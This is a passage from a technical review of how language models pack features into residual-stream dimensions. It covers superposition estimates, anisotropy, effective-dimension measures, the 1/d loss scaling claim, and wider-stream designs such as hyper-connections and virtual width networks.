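| Model | Width d | Measured ε | ε for random directions | Estimated directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
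| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 4.8 × 10⁵ |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 4.0 × 10⁷ |
| Kimi K2 | 7,168 | 0.068 | 0.024 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 4.4 × 10⁷ |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8,192 | 0.061 | 0.022 | 8.5 × 10⁹ |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |

### Problems with the estimate

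The comparison of 277 with 32,000 doesn't show that training packs directions better than chance. The formula for random vectors applies to the most similar pair in a set, whereas many pairs exceed μ + 2σ by construction. If the similarities followed a normal distribution, about 12 million pairs of Llama 2 tokens would exceed that threshold.

Random vectors would fail the same test. Their similarities have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so ε is 2/√d and dε² is 4 at any width. The formula then gives 3.7 directions, even for a set of a million vectors.

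The embeddings overlap more than random directions measured the same way. For Llama 2 7B, ε is 0.065 for the embeddings and 0.031 for random directions, and ε is above the random value in all 31 models of the low class. Guha also found that ε tends to be smaller in wider models, and suggests that larger models may reduce interference rather than add capacity. But random directions also overlap less as the width grows, and relative to them, ε tends to be larger in wider models. It is 1.4 to 1.7 times the random value in the four models with widths up to 2,560, and 2.0 to 4.5 times in the seven with widths of 7,168 or more.

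The two fitted formulas also disagree, by a factor of 54 for Llama 2 7B and by far more at higher overlaps. Both fit the optimised vectors well, but those sets had at most 250 vectors per dimension, while the estimate of 40 million for Llama 2 7B is nearly 10,000 per dimension. The next table compares the formulas with the polynomial construction from the third section, whose overlaps are guaranteed.

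| Width and ε | One fitted constant | Four fitted constants | Polynomial directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 and 0.0645 | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 4.0 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 8,192 and 0.05 | 6.2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 5.6 × 10⁹ |
| 8,192 and 0.09 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |

(The first row uses 64 blocks of 64 coordinates and arithmetic in the finite field with 64 elements.) Guha describes the published estimates as upper bounds, but in every row the polynomials provide more directions than the four-constant formula allows. By contrast, the one-constant formula predicts hundreds of millions of times as many directions at ε = 0.09 as the polynomials provide.

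Guha warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable and recommends using them to compare models. Even those comparisons are doubtful, because the estimate for Llama 2 70B is nearly 200 million times as high as the one for Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same width. Guha attributes the difference to peculiarities of Llama 2 70B's training or architecture.

It is also unclear whether the embeddings are typical of later layers. In models with separate input and output matrices, Guha found that a token's embedding is nearly perpendicular to its output vector, so the layers in between don't simply preserve the initial arrangement. Each token also enters the stream as a single embedding, so the embeddings can tolerate overlaps that would cause errors if many features were active at once. With a tolerated error of η = 0.5, limiting pairwise overlap to ε = 0.0645 guarantees correct readings of absent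 features only when at most seven features are active. Guha says that measuring later layers would be the most direct test of the hypothesis.

### Activations that point in similar directions

Early measurements suggested that language models use very little of their width in later layers. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared the activations of randomly chosen words in GPT-2 and two other models. The average cosine similarity was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and close to 1 in the last layer. Random directions in a space of the same width, 768, would average zero. Researchers call this uneven use of directions anisotropy, and Ethayarajh described the activations as occupying a narrow cone.

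Most of the effect came from a few coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calculated each coordinate's contribution to the average similarity in four models of width 768, including GPT-2. In one of the most anisotropic layers, a single coordinate contributed 88%, and in another, three contributed 27% each.

A single coordinate can confine activations to a cone if it is large on every token. Suppose that 767 coordinates vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, and that the last one is always 30. Its square is 900, and the squares of the others add up to about 767, so two activations have an average cosine similarity of about 900/1,667, or 0.54. Subtracting the constant 30 leaves the activations nearly perpendicular, so the cone takes up only one of the model's 768 dimensions.

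In newer models the largest values often occur only on a few tokens. Very large values confined to particular tokens and coordinates are known as "massive activations" (*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, 2026). According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), they reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama 3 8B are 30 to 40. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that in small GPT-style models, massive activations appear in early layers and then stay in the residual stream.

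A common explanation is that the softmax in attention forces each head's weights to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read must still put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. A massive activation can mark that token. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* cites work showing that massive activations and this concentration of attention occur together but can also occur separately.

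*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether the outliers exist only because the residual stream serves too many purposes. It gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer. The outlier formed again inside that channel, still in a fixed coordinate on the first token, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger. This suggests that the outliers serve some function, though the models were small.

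### Measures of effective dimension

Anisotropy complicates attempts to measure how many dimensions a model uses. Most measures start from the variances λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_d of the activations along their principal components, after subtracting the mean. One of them is the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same result. It equals d if all the variances are equal, and 1 if only one is above zero.

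Another measure, the effective rank, treats the square roots of the variances as shares of a total, p₁ to p_d, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank, an entropy measure, also runs from 1 to d, but many small variances count for more in it than in the participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the two measures can disagree when there are many small variances, even if the effective rank is computed without taking square roots of the variances.

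The participation ratio and the effective rank can differ greatly. Suppose a model has a width of 1,536, like Qwen2.5-1.5B, and one token in a thousand has a value of 8,000 in one coordinate. The other coordinates vary independently with a variance of 1. The large coordinate has a variance of about 64,000, which is 98% of the total, while all the others together have 1,535. The participation ratio is 1.05 and the effective rank is about 820, even though the model uses the other 1,535 dimensions equally.

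*Model Internal Sleuthing* found that in models with very large activations in their middle layers, just one or two components explain 50 to 90% of the variance there. In models without such activations, such as Llama 3 8B, it takes hundreds of components to explain that much.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, avoided the problem by excluding activations of extreme length. They collected 10 million vectors from each of several places in Llama 3.1 8B and calculated each set's effective rank. They also counted how many principal components they had to keep to recover 99% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing all the activations at that place.

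| Activations in a middle layer | Effective rank, share of width | Components needed, share of width |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | about 60% | 39.1% |
| MLP outputs | about 90% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 96.9% |

The effective ranks were similar in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. The last row is strong evidence that the stream uses most of its width. Recovering 99% of the loss is a lenient test when the baseline is a stream of zeros, yet it still required nearly all of the model's dimensions.

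Attention blocks write to a smaller part of the stream. Each head in this model can write to at most 128 dimensions, so the 32 heads could fill all 4,096 only if their subspaces did not overlap. Wang and colleagues suggest that they do overlap, and found that the matrix that projects the heads' outputs into the stream shrinks some directions further. The vectors that determine which tokens a head reads are also spread unevenly across their dimensions. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) found that in Qwen3-0.6B, 50 to 60 of these vectors' 128 dimensions held 90% of the squared length.

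### Many features in few effective dimensions

The effective dimension measures only how variance is distributed, not how many features there are. If features are independent and equally strong, and their directions are evenly spread, the variance is the same in every direction, so the participation ratio is d whether there are d features or a million. The high effective rank of the residual stream is therefore consistent with both the fixed-budget view and heavy superposition.

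A low effective dimension doesn't rule out superposition either. If all the features lie in a subspace with r dimensions, the earlier formulas apply with r in place of d. Suppose a stream of width 8,192 used only 60% of its dimensions, or 4,915. Choosing directions one at a time would then guarantee 2 × 10¹⁰ of them with overlaps below 0.1, instead of 3 × 10¹⁷. That is a huge drop, but it still leaves room for billions of features. With a million features, the number that can be active at once in Vompa's typical case would fall more moderately, from 53 to 32.

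Dimensions with little variance can also hold features, especially rare ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 dimensions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 0.1. The participation ratio is about 12, but later layers can still read the other 990 dimensions by giving them larger weights.

Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of about a million latents on the attention outputs of Llama 3.1 8B. With the usual method, 87% of the latents were dead. They then initialised the latents' directions in the subspace where the activations vary most, and used an optimiser that updates only the latents active on the current data. With these changes, fewer than 1% were dead, leaving roughly 400 live latents per effective dimension.

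The experiment shows that a low effective dimension is compatible with a large live dictionary, but it doesn't show how many of the latents are real features. It also gives a reason to be careful with counts of live latents. An extra training objective, which Gao and colleagues used for their GPT-4 dictionary, can revive dead latents, but Wang and colleagues found that the revived latents improved the reconstruction very little.

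### Overlap between features that occur together

Overlap can help when features are correlated, although all of these calculations treat it as harmful. In the simplest case, two features always have the same strength f and share one dimension. If both have the direction 1, their sum is 2f, and multiplying it by ½ gives the exact strength of each. Half of that value comes from the other feature, so removing the interference would make it wrong.

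The same reasoning weakens the limit on linear readouts that supports the fixed-budget view. The minimum error of σ²(N − d) applies when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. When features are correlated, the minimum is the variance left after removing the d largest principal components of the feature strengths, and this can be close to zero even when N is much larger than d.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tested the idea on real text. The features were the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the", and each was either present or absent in a passage. A network with a ReLU at the output, like those of Elhage and colleagues, compressed and reconstructed the record of which words were present. The researchers knew all the features, as in a toy model, but the correlations between them came from real language.

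In a network of width 1,000, the months of the year formed a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. A linear readout trained on the compressed vectors explained 98% of the variance in the months, although no two months had perpendicular directions. "December" also contributed to the reading of "Christmas", but when all twelve months were present, their contributions almost cancelled out.

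Names connected with the Beatles show how a ReLU can work with helpful overlap. The network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative offset and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

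Some words relied on correlation more than others. In a network of width 800, a linear readout explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear readout.

Narrow networks arranged related words in clusters. The clusters faded as the width grew, but came back when training included weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. This penalty favors a solution that relies entirely on correlations, because the squared lengths of its directions need to add up to only d. The total is close to N when each feature has a direction of length about 1 and a ReLU filters the interference.

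If language models do the same, a high cosine similarity between two features doesn't by itself show how much interference the model tolerates, because that also depends on how often the features occur together. But the evidence comes from a small network that rebuilds lists of words, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* acknowledges that this setup leaves out much of what language models represent.

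Some shapes have a cause other than overlap between features. The same researchers trained a network to say in which compass direction one American city lies from another, using data that never repeated a pair of cities. Its embeddings contained a map, and keeping only the two map coordinates gave 93% accuracy, compared with 98% for the full network. The embeddings of the 1,000 cities formed a pattern because the network needed two numbers for each city.

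### Learned dictionaries compared with random directions

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that random directions come as close to the smallest possible average squared overlap as trained ones do. Reaching that closeness therefore doesn't require training, though some researchers have treated it as a sign that training finds efficient arrangements.

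They measured the interference that remains under the best linear readout of each feature, which need not follow the feature's own direction. For feature i, let hᵢ be the diagonal entry Pᵢᵢ that limited the feature's share of the dimensions in the fixed-budget view. When the readout gives the feature itself a weight of 1, the sum of the squared weights that it gives to all the others is at least

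1/hᵢ − 1.

The hᵢ add up to d, so the total over all features is lowest exactly when they are equal. A set of directions can reach this minimum without being useful. Borobia and colleagues give the example of several copies of the same d perpendicular directions, which reach the minimum even though no reader can tell a feature from its copies.

They then examined 40 published matrices from five model families, of which 24 were sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 were MLP output matrices. The widths ranged from 576 to 4,096, with 4.5 to 85 directions per dimension. All 40 had more interference than the same number of random directions in a space of the same width. The trained matrices had between 1.0055 and 1.2018 times the minimum interference, while the random directions had between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum.

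The excess overlap could have come from the way autoencoders learn, so Borobia and colleagues compared two sets of dictionaries trained by the same method. One set came from ten layers of the small model SmolLM2-135M, and the other from a copy of the model with random weights. The dictionaries for the random copy had 1.0038 to 1.0065 times the minimum overlap, and those for the trained model had more in all ten layers. The excess therefore appears to come from what the model learned, though only one pair of models was tested.

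An excess of at most 20% is small, which suggests that treating directions as random gives roughly the right average interference under the best linear readout. We can infer little from it about raw overlaps. Stretching or squeezing the whole space leaves the hᵢ unchanged, so a dictionary can be close to the minimum even if most of its directions lean toward the same direction. The calculation also includes dead latents, which have directions but no effect on the model.

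Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks to see when training improves on random directions. Networks trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, because some features received much shorter vectors than others. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which also helped in the compressed-computation experiments, came within 0.1% of the minimum.

The advantage of the second group was clearer in a worst-case test. For networks with two features per dimension, Borobia and colleagues calculated the number of active features at which a linear readout with a threshold first fails for at least one feature. At a width of 50, this limit was 4.5 for the trained networks and 3.2 for random directions, a ratio of 1.42. At a width of 400, the limits were 10.5 and 8.9, a ratio of 1.18. The limit for random directions grew almost exactly with the square root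 of the width, as the worst-case theory predicts, and the limit for the trained networks grew more slowly. The wider networks may have needed more training, since all the networks trained for 50,000 steps.

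## Whether widening the residual stream improves a model

If interference reduces accuracy, a wider stream should improve a model even when the narrower one already had room for every direction. With random directions and 20 active features of strength 1, the typical interference in a reading is about 0.05 at a width of 8,192 and 0.035 at a width of 16,384. Both are far below a tolerance of η = 0.5, but small errors in many readings can still shift the model's predicted probabilities. Doubling the width halves the average square of these errors. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that this reduction in interference is a major reason why larger language models have lower loss.

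### The 1/d law in toy networks

Liu and colleagues started from the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses N feature strengths to d numbers and then rebuilds the strengths with a ReLU. They made some features more common than others. Feature i was present with probability pᵢ, and when present, its strength was a random number between 0 and 2. On average, one feature was active per input. The smaller networks had 1,000 features and widths of 10 to 100, and the larger ones had 10,240 features and widths of 8 to 1,024.

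Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the columns of V, so rare features end up with columns close to zero. A reversed form pushes the length of every column towards 1, which makes the network represent nearly all the features.

With strong weight decay, the network represents roughly the d most common features without interference and drops the others. Liu and colleagues call this weak superposition. The loss comes from the dropped features:

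loss ≈ (4/3) × (p_{d+1} + … + p_N),

where 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1 and N much larger than d, this sum is proportional to 1/d^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13%. If the frequencies don't follow a power law, the loss doesn't either.

Under strong superposition, the network represents all the features and the loss comes from their overlaps. Suppose that only feature j is active, with strength f. The false reading for feature i is then (vᵢ · vⱼ)f. The average squared overlap of random directions is 1/d, so

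average squared false reading ≈ f²/d.

The offsets and the ReLU reduce the error further, but in the experiments they did not change how the error depended on width. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss of the larger networks as a power of 1/d. The exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. Doubling the width therefore roughly halved the loss in all three cases.

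In each network, up to about d²/2 of the most common features had columns longer than 1, and the overlaps among their trained directions were more equal in size than those among random directions. Their average squared overlap was still close to 1/d, because no arrangement can make it much smaller when N is much larger than d. The law did not hold when a few features were far more common than the rest. The common features then had more space, the rare ones were packed closer together, and the exponent rose to roughly 2(α − 1).

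Liu and colleagues kept the number of features, N, fixed while they changed the width, d. The total error is a sum over all N readings, so it depends on N as well as d. A wider model that also represented more features would lose part of the gain from its extra width.

### The fit to open language models

To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the output matrix as its direction. They examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. No token had a row of length zero, and the vocabularies were much larger than the widths, so by this definition all the models were in strong superposition. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, but the values were too scattered for them to fit a line.

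Their link from overlap to loss starts with a final vector that points exactly along the correct token's row. Every other token then gets a score s that depends on its overlap with that row. The softmax exponentiates the scores, and for small s,

e^s ≈ 1 + s + s²/2.

In this argument, the terms in s depend mainly on which words can replace one another in a text, while the terms in s² are proportional to 1/d on average. So the part of the loss that depends on width should also be proportional to 1/d.

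Liu and colleagues measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

loss = C/d^β + constant.

The fit used the same C and β for all the models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. It gave β = 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained in 2022, β was calculated by multiplying two exponents. In an earlier fit, loss fell with the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and in the paper's own fit, the number of parameters grew with width to the power 2.52. The result is β = 0.88 ± 0.06.

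Weak superposition would fit these results badly if tokens are the right features. In the four collections, the frequency of the i-th most common token was roughly proportional to 1/i, so the dropped tokens' share of the text would be about ln(N/d)/ln N for N tokens and width d. With 50,000 tokens, doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 would reduce that share by 17%, whereas an exponent of 0.91 means a reduction of 47%.

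### Why the exponent does not identify the cause

Shi and colleagues object that a matching exponent does not identify the mechanism that produces the loss. Liu and colleagues themselves call treating tokens as features a "naive mapping". A model also represents many properties that are not tokens, and it uses the output matrix only in the last step. The measured overlaps add little evidence, because random rows would also have an average squared overlap of 1/d.

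The derivation also assumes that the final vector has length 1 after normalisation, but the usual normalisation gives it a length of about √d before a learned rescaling. At that length the scores would be √d times larger, and s² would not fall with width. Liu and colleagues found that the rows' lengths hardly depended on model size, so the learned rescaling would have to remove the extra factor of √d for the derivation to hold.

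The most serious problem is that width grew together with depth and parameter count in all of these models. In the Chinchilla calculation, for example, the exponent for width is just the exponent for parameters multiplied by 2.52. Any theory in which loss falls with roughly the cube root of the parameter count would fit equally well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth may contribute a term of similar size.

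Other mechanisms could make wider models do better. Liu and colleagues cite a model in which many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, so averaging over them gives a loss proportional to 1/d without superposition. They consider it less relevant to language models because it assumes more parameters than the task needs. The softmax bottleneck would also limit narrow models. In a larger group of theories, models learn common patterns before rare ones, and the loss follows a power law because the pattern frequencies do.

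If interference between N features causes the width-dependent loss, that loss should vanish once d reaches N, a prediction that could help separate these explanations. If the features are tokens, Qwen2.5-32B would have to be about 30 times as wide to reach that point. Liu and colleagues note that the loss may keep falling beyond it, since the vocabulary may be only a lower bound on the number of independent things in language.

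### Width against depth at a fixed number of parameters

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the effects of width and depth. They proposed the formula

loss = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/d + c₃/L + constant,

where τ measures the amount of training and L is the number of layers. The width term stands for interference. The depth term assumes that many layers make similar corrections with independent errors, which partly cancel when the layers' outputs add up.

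The paper estimates the width term, the depth term and the constant from only six Pythia models, and describes this evidence as less conclusive than the evidence for the training term. The Chinchilla models cover more combinations of width and depth and also fit the formula. The Farseer models can't be used to separate the width and depth terms because their width is exactly proportional to their depth.

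For a fixed number of parameters (about 12Ld²), the formula gives the lowest loss when

d/L = c₂/(2c₃),

which is about 64 for Chinchilla. At this ratio, width accounts for two thirds of the loss due to limited size and depth for one third. Doubling the width and dividing the number of layers by four would halve the width term but quadruple the depth term, so this part of the loss would rise by 67%.

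Smaller changes in shape have little effect on loss. Liu and Gore put the penalty at less than 5% of the reducible loss for width-to-depth ratios between about 20 and 180, although their formula gives about 7% at the ends of that range. Kaplan and colleagues also found earlier that a transformer's shape has little effect on its loss. The ratio is 80 in Qwen2.5-32B, 77 in Kimi K3 and 118 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though Liu and Gore expect that a mixture of experts may shift the best value.

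According to the formula, increasing width alone isn't a particularly efficient way to use parameters. In a model with the best shape, doubling only the width would quadruple the number of parameters and remove a third of the loss due to limited size. Increasing both width and depth to reach the same number of parameters would remove 37%.

These are fits to existing models. A controlled experiment would train models with the same number of parameters but different shapes, over a range wide enough to distinguish the two terms clearly. Independent replication is also lacking. The two 2026 papers that Guo and colleagues cite as support for the 1/d law in language models both come from the group that proposed it.

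### Hyper-connections

A more direct test is to widen the residual stream while leaving the attention and MLP blocks at their old width. Zhu and colleagues introduced a way to do this in 2024, called hyper-connections. Each token has n streams, x₁ to x_n, each with d entries. A block takes a weighted sum of them as its input:

u = a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n

If F(u) is the block's output, the new value of stream i is

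xᵢ′ = tᵢ₁x₁ + … + tᵢₙx_n + bᵢF(u).

The model uses weights a to read from the streams, weights b to write to them, and table t to mix them. In the common version, it recalculates all three for each token. There are typically four or fewer streams, according to *GHC* (2026).

*Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) notes that the extra computation is small because the blocks still take in and return d numbers. With n = 4 and d = 4,096, calculating a, b and t takes about 400,000 parameters per block, while a standard attention block has 67 million. Moving data adds more overhead. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek, counts about 34d numbers read or written per block to maintain four streams, compared with 3d for an ordinary stream.

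Xie and colleagues also found that hyper-connections can make training unstable. A signal passes through one mixing table after another, so small amplifications multiply. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the combined tables amplified signals up to 3,000-fold, and the loss rose suddenly around step 12,000.

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections prevent mixing from amplifying the streams. Every mixing table must have nonnegative entries, with each row and each column adding up to 1, which the model ensures by alternately rescaling the rows and columns. Multiplying two such tables gives another of the same kind, so mixing can't amplify the streams however many layers there are. It also leaves their average unchanged. With four streams, training took 6.7% longer.

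In preliminary experiments with the original design, learned mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022. Adding learned reading weights increased the reduction to 0.025, and adding learned writing weights as well increased it to 0.027. DeepSeek-V4 uses the constrained design with four streams. *Motif 3* (2026) does too, with a change in scale that prevents extreme activations in deep layers.

### Virtual width

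*Virtual Width Networks* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a more general design. The stream is r times as wide as the blocks, starting with the token embeddings. The model divides each block's input and output into m pieces and the stream into n pieces of the same size, so r equals n/m, which need not be a whole number. Small tables of weights combine the stream's pieces into the block's input and distribute the block's output back over the stream. After the last layer, a linear map reduces the stream to d entries.

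For a standard layer of width 4,096, the paper's formulas imply about 0.1% more arithmetic with r = 1.5 and about 5% more with r = 8. With r = 1.5, the activations stored during training take about 9% more memory.

The table shows the gains for a mixture-of-experts model with 0.8 billion active parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. The accuracy is a weighted average over several benchmarks. The last column shows what a 1/d law would predict if interference at the original width accounted for 0.04 of the loss.

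| Stream width | Reduction in loss | Gain in accuracy, points | Reduction under a 1/d law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.020 | 3.2 | 0.020 |
| 4 times | 0.028 | 3.5 | 0.030 |
| 8 times | 0.035 | 4.2 | 0.035 |

ByteDance's researchers instead fitted a straight line in which each doubling of the width lowers the loss by 0.0069. But the first doubling lowered it by 0.020, so the ordinary model's loss is above the line. If the line is right, about 0.013 of the gain comes from replacing the ordinary connections and the rest from widening the stream. The 1/d curve fits the three results about as well without assuming a separate gain from the new connections, and three widths are too few to show which fit is right.

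A larger model, with 3.3 billion active parameters and a stream eight times as wide, reached the ordinary model's loss with 40% of the tokens. The gap in loss between the two models grew from 0.025 early in training to 0.032 after 3 trillion tokens. ByteDance's researchers consider widths of 1.5 to 4 times more practical on current hardware, because wider streams require too much memory access and communication between chips.

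### More room for features or better signal flow

Four streams have 4d entries between them, but they don't give features the same freedom as one stream of width 4d. A block writes the same vector F(u) to every stream, multiplied by that stream's writing weight. If two features have directions v and w in the block's output, their directions across the four streams are

(b₁v, b₂v, b₃v, b₄v) and (b₁w, b₂w, b₃w, b₄w).

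These two directions have the same cosine similarity as v and w. Mixing doesn't change it, because it treats both features alike. Features that one block writes for a token therefore overlap as much as they did in the narrow stream. Virtual width has a similar restriction, because a block still returns only d numbers, so the features it writes for a token can occupy at most d of the wider stream's dimensions.

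Extra streams can keep different blocks' features separate. If one block writes only to the first stream and another only to the second, a later block can read the first block's features without interference from the second's. This increases storage, but each block still receives d numbers, so all the features it reads together have to share d dimensions.

The experiment with learned mixing alone suggests that much of the gain is due to signal flow. In that version, each block read the plain average of the streams and wrote its output equally to all of them. If mixing had left the average unchanged, as DeepSeek's constraint requires, the average would have behaved exactly like an ordinary residual stream, and the extra streams would have had no effect. The gain of 0.022 must therefore come from mixing that changed how strongly earlier blocks' outputs contributed to the average. Such mixing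 may have used the extra storage, but the gain doesn't show that the ordinary stream had run out of directions.

*xHC* (2026) and *KromHC* (2026) argue that a single stream restricts the flow of information between layers. *Virtual Width Networks* compares its stream to a memory of earlier layers. With r = 8, the stream could keep the outputs of the last eight layers in full, or those of the last 64 layers at one eighth of their size. The stored vectors in Kimi K3 give its blocks similar access to earlier outputs. The gains from virtual width can't come from removing the softmax bottleneck, because the model reduces the stream to d entries before it scores the tokens.

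The improvement may also come from easier training. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) attributes more stable training and higher benchmark scores to multiple streams, and ByteDance's larger model needed fewer tokens to reach the same loss. If that model had only learned faster early on, its advantage would normally have shrunk as training continued, but it grew. Faster training and reduced interference are not entirely separate explanations, because superposition changed how quickly the loss fell in the toy networks of *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026).

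A better test would be to measure the interference between features in ordinary and widened versions of the same model. *Ablate and Rescue* notes that most methods for studying a model's internals assume a single stream and don't transfer directly to models with several. Researchers have only begun to examine how trained models use the extra streams, according to *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026).
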